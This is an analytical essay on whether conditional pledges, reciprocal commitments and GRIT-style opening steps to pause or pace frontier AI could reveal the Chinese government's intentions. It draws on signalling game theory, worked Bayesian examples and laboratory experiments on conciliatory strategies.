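# Conditional and Reciprocal Frontier AI Commitments as Tests of Chinese Intentions

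## What a conditional AI pledge is and what it is meant to find out

A conditional AI pledge is a promise to hold back some part of AI development if a rival makes and keeps a matching promise. In most current proposals the rivals are the United States and China, and the promise covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest of these models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are behind, though people dispute by how much. Those who want restraint mostly want time for safety work to catch up. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts "capability restraint" as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety itself and better evaluation of risk.

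A conditional pledge can also test China's intentions. If the United States offers to slow AI development provided China does the same, China's response may show whether its government wants restraint on both sides or only wants the United States to stop.

American officials have mostly assumed that China would not pause. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Bessent and disagrees. The think tank saw signs of an opening for talks and thought it "far more foolish not to test that opening" than to try and fail. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, asks more bluntly what would stop the heads of the leading American companies from agreeing on a mutual pause and taking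 it to China's leader.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been close to both positions. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if American law slowed American companies was "absolutely correct". On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he put the chance of China joining at "very low" and added, "but we should try". Those two remarks are consistent if the offer requires no sacrifice until China accepts, since such an offer can be worth making even when acceptance is unlikely.

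Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter repeatedly proposes a bilateral agreement and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China. The supporter says that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, and cites the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China signs. That is true of the people quoted, but others do want the United States to move first, for a while, to see what happens. A temporary first move carries different risks from a bilateral agreement and produces different evidence.

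### Two instruments

Conditional and reciprocal commitments can each apply to a pause or to pacing. A pause stops a defined kind of AI development for a time. Pacing slows the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei (2026) makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where pacing lets model training continue but gives companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have. The difference matters politically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace.

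Under a conditional pledge, nothing happens until both sides act. Suppose Washington announces that American companies will start no training run above a certain size for six months, beginning on the day Beijing imposes the same limit and both admit inspectors. If Beijing declines, American companies train as before. Anthropic floated something close to this in June 2026. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the idea accurately enough as a conditional, collective suspension: frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together, under effective verification, and the arrangement would fail without both the United States and China. (Verification means ways of checking that the other side is keeping its promise.)

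An opening step is a limited act of restraint that one side takes on its own while publicly inviting the other to match it. For example, Washington could require American companies to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor, announce that the rule will expire after six months, and invite Beijing to adopt it too. The rule would slow American companies from the first day, whatever Beijing did. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy built from such steps, called GRIT.

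The boldest current version comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate hard. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, development would resume, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. As in an opening step, restraint comes first and the response determines what follows. But the pause is far from limited, and the whole plan depends on reading Beijing's response correctly.

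Restraint that doesn't invite others to reciprocate is different from a conditional pledge. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives better security and alignment as the main reasons and presents the company's voluntary measures as groundwork for American legislation. Chinese officials may have noticed, but if no Chinese company delays anything in reply, that is weak evidence about Beijing's intentions, because the measures were aimed at American lawmakers and American competitors.

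People also confuse both instruments with the if-then commitment, in which a dangerous capability is the trigger. For example, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, developers should have security strong enough to keep people and AI systems from stealing their critical software. This duty depends on the technology and not on what China does, so a developer that honours it learns nothing about Chinese intentions. The forms can be combined. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue suggests that both countries agree now on a red line that would trigger a joint pause later. The pause would require both countries' consent and would begin when AI reached the agreed capability.

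### Who can promise what

Governments, companies and groups of researchers all make statements about slowing AI development, and news coverage tends not to distinguish between them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but doing so did not commit them to slowing down.

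Anthropic committed in September, alone, to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Company pledges so often come with conditions because a company cannot bind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the industry converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no laboratory can risk one alone. Companies also cannot freely make binding agreements with one another. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that some people think the president could use antitrust law against an industry agreement. In their account, the companies would have to settle on a standard and a way of checking it. The government would then have to clear the legal barriers, write the agreement into rules so that nobody could defect, and eventually extend it abroad.

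Governments can compel AI companies to act, so a pledge by the United States would mean something that a pledge by Anthropic does not. Despite its dislike of regulation, the Trump administration used this power that summer, when it made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the United States and China to slow down together, but *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both presidents seemed uninterested. Those appeals came from companies, so even if Beijing dismissed them, it was not turning down an American offer. Likewise, a Chinese developer's signature does not commit the Chinese state.

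### Three possible Chinas

An American pledge could help distinguish three main possibilities about China's government, because each would tend to produce a different reply. The government may be a sincere counterpart, one that prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage while the other side holds back, and it may trust the American offer. It may be a distrustful sincere counterpart, which has the same preference but refuses because it expects to be cheated. Or it may be an insincere counterpart, which would accept American restraint and carry on as before, secretly or openly.

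| China's government | What it wants | Reply to a conditional pledge | Reply to an opening step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and trusting | Restraint on both sides | Accepts and complies | Matches it |
| Sincere but distrustful | Restraint on both sides | Refuses, or demands proof first | Waits, and may match if the step looks real |
| Insincere | American restraint only | Refuses, or accepts and cheats | Ignores it, or matches for show |

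The distrustful case weakens the test the most. Suppose an American official thinks the three cases equally likely and expects only the trusting government to accept. Before the offer, the official puts the chance that China wants mutual restraint at two in three, because both the trusting and the distrustful governments want it. If Beijing refuses, the official rules out the trusting case, and the chance falls to one in two. An official who had never considered distrust, and who thought a trusting China and an insincere one equally likely, would lower the chance from one in two to zero after the same refusal.

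If verification is weak, an insincere government has good reason to accept the pledge and cheat. A sincere government that trusts the Americans also accepts, so the only government that refuses is one that wants the deal but doubts the Americans. The official who began at two in three would then have to treat a Chinese "yes" as slightly bad news and a "no" as proof of sincerity. Real governments are unlikely to divide this neatly, but a refusal is still poor evidence that China is racing, and an acceptance is not much better as evidence of sincerity without a way to check compliance.

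There are reasons to take the distrustful case seriously. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say that the American call to slow down and the American refusal to stop both aim to contain China. State media would print that whether or not the leadership believed it, but a sincere official in Beijing could reach the same view from American documents. Anthropic has argued that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Amodei's own plan calls for both coordinating with China and "holding the line on export controls", the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

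A sincere government may also refuse because the terms are bad. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, an offer on those terms cannot test sincerity, because China would refuse it whether or not it was sincere.

There is fairly good evidence that Beijing worries about AI, but it does not establish whether Beijing would restrain its own developers in return for American restraint. An AFP report in Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), says that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. The Center for American Progress suggests a self-interested motive. A rogue system that spread chaos could threaten the party's rule, and the party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American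 laboratory than from a Chinese one. That would give Beijing a strong reason to want American restraint, but a government with no intention of reciprocating could be just as frightened.

### Many hands in one government

"China" in the table above stands for a party leadership, several ministries, regulators and competing companies, which need not agree. In mid-September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six major risks from AI. The first was a direct threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen also named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as signs of a leap in the power of cyberattacks. Yet at almost the same time Beijing rejected US calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects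 US calls to slow development*), and the foreign ministry described Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Meanwhile the State Council, China's cabinet, was continuing with "AI Plus", a strategy for spreading AI through industry, research and daily life. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) discusses the strategy alongside the security ministry's warnings.

This looks more like a division of labour than hypocrisy. A security service warns, a foreign ministry fends off foreign pressure and an economic programme keeps its targets. The office that issues a response therefore matters as much as the wording. A spokesman's dismissal is easy to reverse, but a regulator's order to Chinese developers would be much harder to explain away. Leicht and Singer think that Beijing's rejection probably reflected geopolitics, and that it may change as Chinese companies see dangerous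 behaviour in their own models.

The American side is also divided. In the autumn of 2026, the companies asked for a slower pace, the president showed no interest, and the Treasury secretary said a pause was impossible. Chinese officials who want to know whether an American pledge is sincere must distinguish between the same three cases, with the countries' roles reversed.

### Two standards

A pledge is useful as a test if it meets two standards. First, it must lead a sincere government, even a distrustful one, to respond differently from an insincere one, which is called separation. Second, if China does not match the restraint, the United States must lose no more than it knowingly put at risk.

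Limiting loss conflicts with distinguishing between intentions. A conditional pledge limits loss very well, because a refusal leaves everything as it was and the danger comes later, if China accepts and cheats. But it is a poor way to tell a distrustful government from an insincere one, because both can refuse in the same words. An opening step lets a distrustful government watch American restraint before it commits itself. Washington is certain to lose something by taking that step, and an expiry date limits the loss only if Washington really lets the step lapse.

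Making the step smaller does not solve this problem. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment and model control. It argues that the United States might gain from doing so even if China published nothing, since safer Chinese models would be safer for everyone. The policy is attractive and a country that follows it loses almost nothing, but this also makes it a weak test, because an insincere government could publish such papers without giving up anything it wanted to keep.

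## Signalling theory: when a matched pledge reveals intentions

A step is a good test of a government's intentions if matching it takes enough sacrifice to put off an insincere government, but not so much that it also puts off a sincere but nervous one. Political scientists have studied such steps since the 1990s, mostly with games in which two states decide whether to cooperate and neither knows what the other wants. In these models, a suitable step nearly always exists. Whether one exists for AI depends on how much a government could gain by winning trust and then cheating, and on how likely it is to be caught.

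### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives simple payoffs for both games, which the tables below apply to AI. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

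**Prisoner's dilemma: both governments are insincere**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| US races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

**Assurance game: both governments are sincere**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| US races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns the United States 2 instead of 1 if China holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if China races, so racing is better by 1 either way. In the assurance game, racing is still better by 1 if China races, but worse by 1 if China holds back. A sincere American government should therefore hold back once it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

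A sincere but distrustful government has the preferences of the assurance game, but it races because it thinks the other side is less than 50% likely to show restraint. From outside, it looks just like a government in a prisoner's dilemma, so China's present conduct cannot settle what China wants. The sincere government's caution is sometimes correct, because if it faces an insincere government, the only stable outcome is that both race.

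### How large the step must be

Suppose that matching a step led to lasting joint restraint and gave nobody a later chance to cheat. The step would then distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one if the insincere government would lose more by matching than it would gain from joint restraint, and the sincere government would lose less than it would gain. This test depends on what China would give up by matching. A limit on training runs set above anything Chinese companies could afford would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a Chinese match would be uninformative. What America gives up matters for Beijing's judgement of Washington.

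A later chance to cheat makes the problem harder. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed it in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the version Yoder and Haynes describe, two states play two rounds. Each knows its own preferences but not the other's. They choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, see each other's choice, and then choose again for different, usually higher, stakes.

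The payoffs in the tables are enough to work out how large the first step must be. Let *s* be the stakes of the first round as a fraction of the stakes of the second, and let *t* be the chance that each side gives the other of being sincere. An insincere government that holds back in the first round gives up *s* compared with racing, whatever the other side does. In return, it may get to exploit a sincere opponent in the second round, which is worth 2. Since the opponent is sincere with probability *t*, pretending is worth 2*t* on average. Pretending does not pay if

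*s* > 2*t*.

A sincere government faces a different calculation. If the other side is also sincere, holding back gains *s* at once and 2 later. If the other side is insincere, holding back loses *s*. The risk is worth taking if

*t*(*s* + 2) > (1 − *t*)*s*.

When both conditions hold, sincere governments hold back in the first round, insincere ones race, and each side learns what the other is.

| Chance each side gives the other of being sincere | Smallest first step that an insincere government won't fake | Largest first step that a sincere government will risk |
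|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | No limit |

Kydd concluded that sincere states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because some size of first step works at every level of trust. But the range of sizes that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. If the other side has a one in ten chance of being sincere, the first step has to be worth between 20% and 25% of everything that comes after it, and nobody can measure the stakes of AI policy that finely. Pairs of sincere players in Yoder and Haynes' laboratory also cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, so people seem to be more cautious than it assumes.

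The lower limit is the more serious difficulty for AI. If each side gives the other one chance in four of being sincere, the first step must put at stake at least half as much as the whole later contest. A 60-day delay is worth far less than half of what a government might expect from a lasting lead in AI. An insincere government could match the delay in full, gain trust, and then abandon its commitments when it mattered. Several steps in a row would help, because an insincere government would have to give something up at each one and its losses would add up. This is a reason to prefer a graduated plan like Osgood's GRIT to a single gesture, and to expect little from the first few rounds.

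### Matching for show

In Kydd's game, each side can see what the other has done. But with AI, a government could announce a limit and let a secret laboratory ignore it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" to discuss how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

The condition is easy to write down. Suppose that secret racing gains a government *G* if nobody notices and loses it *L* if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is *d*. Faking a match does not pay if

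*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from undetected cheating is three times the loss from being caught, inspectors must catch more than three cheats in four to deter cheating, and more than nine in ten if the gain is nine times the loss. Raising the penalty is as useful as improving the inspections, but the gain from a decisive lead in AI could be far larger than any penalty one government can impose on another.

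Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. In the nineteenth month, the time needed falls below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the pause is worth. The pause could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement would not work even at the start if it cost twice as much.

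Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the security risk of being inspected. As Gan acknowledges, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the centre works and where to attack it. A sincere government might therefore accept a limit on training but refuse inspections, as an insincere one probably would too.

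### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs by distinguishing whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because the government recovers part of what it spent on them if war comes.

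CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The last column of the table below adds a version of each that would suit a pledge to slow down.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples from CSET | In a slowdown pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies | A published law with penalties for ignoring the limit |
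| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, test facilities | Abandoning a training run halfway through |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Paying for inspections over several years |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards | Chips placed abroad, which the host can seize if the sender cheats |

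Some of CSET's examples would be weak tests of a willingness to slow down, because a government that meant to race would also want good test facilities and models that its engineers could understand.

A deeper problem with sunk costs is that an aggressive government can be willing to bear larger ones than a restrained government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows this formally for a different promise from a slowdown, an American assurance that the United States would not use very powerful AI to destroy other states. The adversary must decide whether to start a preventive war before the United States develops such AI. Suppose that this war would be a loss of 4 for the United States and that dominating the adversary would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government. A restrained government would spend up to 4 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one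 would spend up to 14, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance as well. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the adversary can learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

In Kydd's game, a government that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit the other side. An insincere government loses more by this, because a sincere one doesn't want that chance anyway. A pledge to hold back AI development is therefore a better signal than a pledge to spend money, provided that holding back denies an insincere government something it wants now. If holding back only delays getting it, Patell and Guest's objection still applies.

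Tying hands can make a government keep a promise without revealing its intentions. If the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain, restrained and aggressive governments will both keep it, so observers can't tell from compliance which kind they face. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often conflated commitment and signalling before Fearon separated them. A well-policed pacing deal may be worth making with an insincere China, but China's compliance would then be poor evidence that it would keep the deal without policing.

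Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty, since a state that had won overwhelming power might stop caring what others thought. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, and suggest that the United States could house many of its chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. They also think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to the most ambitious mechanisms of this kind.

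### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much an American official could learn from China's reply to an offer. Before making the offer, the official thinks there is a 25% chance that China's government is sincere and trusting, a 25% chance that it is sincere but distrustful, and a 50% chance that it is insincere. The official can try an easy step, such as publishing safety research, or a more demanding one that includes inspections.

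| | Cheap step | Costly, checked step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sincere, trusting government matches | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that a sincere, distrustful government matches | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that an insincere government matches | 80% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a match | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Chance that China is sincere, after a match | 48% | 89% |
| Chance that China is sincere, after a refusal | 56% | 39% |

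For the costly step, the two sincere governments together contribute 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20 to the chance of a match. The insincere government contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If China matches, the chance that it is sincere is 0.20 / 0.225, or about 89%, a large increase from the official's initial 50%.

A refusal can be much weaker evidence of intentions than a match. It lowers the chance only to 39%, because a distrustful government refuses the costly step nine times in ten.

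A refusal is also the more likely reply, with a probability above three in four, even though the official initially thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely. Anyone making such an offer should expect an answer that leaves the main question open and decide beforehand how to respond.

The cheap step is nearly worthless. As with a poorly verified pledge, a match is slightly bad news.

Two changes to the costly step show why effort should go into good inspections and into reducing Chinese distrust. If inspections were so poor that an insincere government could match for show 40% of the time, a match would leave the official's estimate of the chance of sincerity at 50%, where it started. If the United States instead did something that made a distrustful government willing to match half the time, a match would raise the estimate to 92% and a refusal would lower it to 30%. The best theoretical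 case for an opening step is that it reduces Chinese distrust, which makes a refusal more informative.

### Can a government know another's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato is skeptical of exercises like this. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, because the information they would need is extraordinarily hard to get. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies this argument to the two countries. Since neither can be confident about the other's intentions, each feels compelled to build up its forces and alliances, and the other responds in kind.

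Kydd and three other scholars challenged an earlier version of Rosato's argument in a published exchange, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). One good reply to Rosato is that a government doesn't need to be confident about the other side's intentions. In the assurance game above, a sincere state should show restraint once it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. An official whose estimate has risen from 50% to 89% is still uncertain, but has good reason to try a somewhat larger step. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state cannot keep assuming the worst after receiving evidence against it.

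Rosato's side also raises what Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". When states feel insecure, cooperative gestures are too dangerous even for sincere states, and when they feel safe, insincere states make the same gestures. Kydd answers that some intermediate step always exists. This is mathematically correct, but the critics seem to have a practical point, because a government could easily miss a window as small as the one between 0.20 and 0.25, and it wouldn't know afterwards whether its step had been too small or too large.

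Intentions can also change, because a new leader may want something else or the same leader may become more ambitious as victory comes within reach. Patell and Guest argue that a state will accept this risk only if the chance that a restrained rival turns aggressive is smaller than the loss from acting now divided by the loss from being exploited later. If exploitation would be 20 times as bad as acting now, a 5% chance of a change of heart is enough to undo the reassurance. In their model, acting now means a preventive war. In a pacing deal it would only mean racing again, which is a much smaller loss, so an even smaller chance of a change of heart could break the deal.

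Short commitments reduce this problem because a six-month step only needs intentions to hold for six months, and each renewal tests them again. Patell and Guest similarly argue that diplomacy can keep refreshing assurances as leaders and aims change. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers another response, using a model of a declining state that has to judge a rising one. If the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, the rising state has less to gain from dishonest cooperation, so its cooperation becomes more credible. The inequalities above give the same result. If a hedge halves what an insincere government can gain by exploiting trust, the smallest useful first step is half as large.

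For AI, hedging could mean keeping American laboratories ready to resume quickly, or keeping the export controls. A hedge can make a Chinese match more credible, but it can also make one less likely, because a distrustful government in Beijing might see the hedge as the real policy and the pledge as cover for it.

A matched pledge can still reveal intentions when both sides are uncertain about each other. This uncertainty makes refusals more common, because Beijing also wonders whether Washington will cheat, but it makes pretending less attractive. An insincere China gains from feigned restraint only if the United States is sincere and trusts it later. The less likely Beijing thinks that is, the less it will give up to pretend, which is why the smallest useful step in the table shrinks as trust falls. Haynes and Yoder published a further model in 2020, and Yoder and Haynes group it with several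 others that extend Kydd's reasoning to rivals whose relative power is shifting. In these models too, sincere states can reassure each other, at least in theory.

### What recent models of an AI race assume

Several models from 2026 describe when two rivals would restrain AI development out of self-interest. They mostly assume that each side's preferences are known, so they are more relevant to whether an agreement could last than to what a pledge would reveal.

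*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model has two players who choose once, simultaneously, between two policies, so neither can take an opening step and watch the reply. It also treats the cost of a misaligned superintelligence as an objective fact. The authors say a sequence of moves would be more realistic and conjecture that different beliefs about the danger would change the result.

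Countries in Gan's model have time to respond, and each can advance in secret. But Gan assumes the national payoffs and the follower's path, and takes several inputs from a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that thought the danger much smaller would see less benefit in pausing and would spend less on monitoring. Gan also finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when a pause is supportable, so two governments that both wanted the pause could still fail to reach it because each expected the other to race.

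Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms and say that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete halt to full speed. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest models for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

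The model's pacing equilibrium also complicates any test of a country that is behind. Two firms that are level slow down together near the limit of what is safe. If one firm trails, it races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. If competition between the United States and China worked this way, a China that was behind would refuse to slow down even if it would gladly keep to a safe pace once it caught up.

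## Laboratory and survey experiments on conciliatory steps

In experiments, people often answer a small, announced concession with one of their own, even when they are competitive by temperament. But distrustful people discount concessions heavily. Since the 1960s, laboratory researchers have mostly tested whether a strategy wins cooperation, and much less often whether a player's response reveals what that player wants.

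### The rules of GRIT

Charles Osgood set out graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke new threats, and he wanted one side to start running it backwards. That side should:

1. announce each step in advance, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension;
2. carry out the steps on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing;
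3. invite a response without demanding a particular one;
4. choose steps that the other side can check;
5. keep the ability to retaliate, and use it in a limited way if the other side exploits a step;
6. vary the steps, and take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

An essay from the Belfer Center adds that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

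In an AI version of this approach, Washington might announce three steps over a year. American companies would first disclose the computing power behind their largest training runs, then wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and finally limit the size of new runs. The third step would go ahead only if China had done something comparable after the first two. Beijing could choose its own reply, such as admitting outside evaluators to its laboratories. That freedom makes it easier for China to respond but makes the response harder to judge, because Beijing can pick a step that gives up little.

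Under tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. If two players using it are already racing, they keep racing. GRIT and conditional pledges both offer a way out, but a conditional pledge requires the other side to trust an offer before it has seen any restraint.

| | If both sides are already racing | If the other side doesn't respond | If the other side exploits restraint |
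|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Keep racing | Keep racing | Race on the next move |
| Conditional pledge | Keep racing and make an offer | Keep racing | Withdraw |
| GRIT | Take a small announced step | Take more small steps for a time | Retaliate in proportion, then try again |

### What the laboratory tests found

In most tests of GRIT, a person plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenter has programmed. *Inducing Trust* (Pilisuk and Skolnick, 1968) reports an early test. In arms-race games of this type, matching the player's moves and following a conciliatory strategy were both very effective, so these games don't show that going first is better than matching. In versions that added inspections and surprise attacks, players tended to use the inspections to deceive, and some attacked out of fear even when an attack had almost no chance of success.

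Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University who reviewed the evidence on GRIT in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978, ran more direct comparisons. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), Lindskold and Collins had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent, announced specific choices and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. Of the other three, one made deceitful announcements, one played tit-for-tat without announcements, and one cooperated half the time. GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the others, and it worked as well with groups as with individuals, which is encouraging because governments mostly decide in groups. But the samples were small, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of the game, when all four opponents were cooperating consistently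 without announcements.

A later experiment is more relevant to a test of intentions. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, first classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. For ten rounds the opponent cooperated half the time, and for the next ten it followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated every time. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

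A strategy that persuades competitive people to cooperate is useful for getting restraint, but their cooperation no longer shows that they are cooperative by nature. With AI, a well-designed series of steps might likewise lead an insincere Chinese government to match American restraint for as long as matching served its interests. American officials would then know little about what it would do if those interests changed.

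These two experiments cannot show which parts of GRIT matter, because the GRIT opponent differed from the others in several ways. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz 1991) tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Eighty people played a six-choice game, described as an arms race, against an opponent who used either GRIT or tit-for-tat and either communicated or did not. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication also reduced attempts to deceive the GRIT player. But people exploited GRIT more often than tit-for-tat, and Betz thought the strategy might need changes to prevent this. An American opening step would probably carry the same risk, which is the main argument for keeping early steps small.

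The evidence for retaining strength is more mixed. Unconditional cooperation failed in the 1983 experiment, which suggests that players respect an opponent who can hit back, but the unconditionally cooperative opponent also made no announcements, which may also explain the failure. Another experiment varied how hard an opponent retaliated before making a series of honest promises. People whose opponent had retaliated in equal measure cooperated more at first, but the effect faded, presumably because the opponent did not punish anyone who exploited the promises. An opponent who had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse.

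Games between two real players also support mixing openness with firmness. In a doctoral thesis, Santa Barbara (1972) compared pairs who settled into cooperation with pairs who settled into conflict, and found that the cooperative pairs had used "cautious trust", a combination of cooperative signals and firmness. Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory studies and studies of relations between countries in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, and similarly concluded that a policy of general reciprocity usually works, with unilateral initiatives added when both sides are stuck in competition. The present AI race fits that last condition fairly well, so the laboratory record gives some support to trying an opening step.

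### Can players tell who is sincere?

Yoder and Haynes directly tested how players reveal their intentions, using the two-round game from Kydd's model. Their 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, played between 24 and 43 games in each session. The computer gave each player either sincere preferences (those of the assurance game) or insincere ones (those of the prisoner's dilemma). Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was sincere, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice the second-round stakes. After seeing the first move, each player guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

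Larger cooperative steps were stronger evidence that a player was sincere. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice the second. About half of all players were sincere, so a small cooperative step only slightly raised the chance that a player was sincere.

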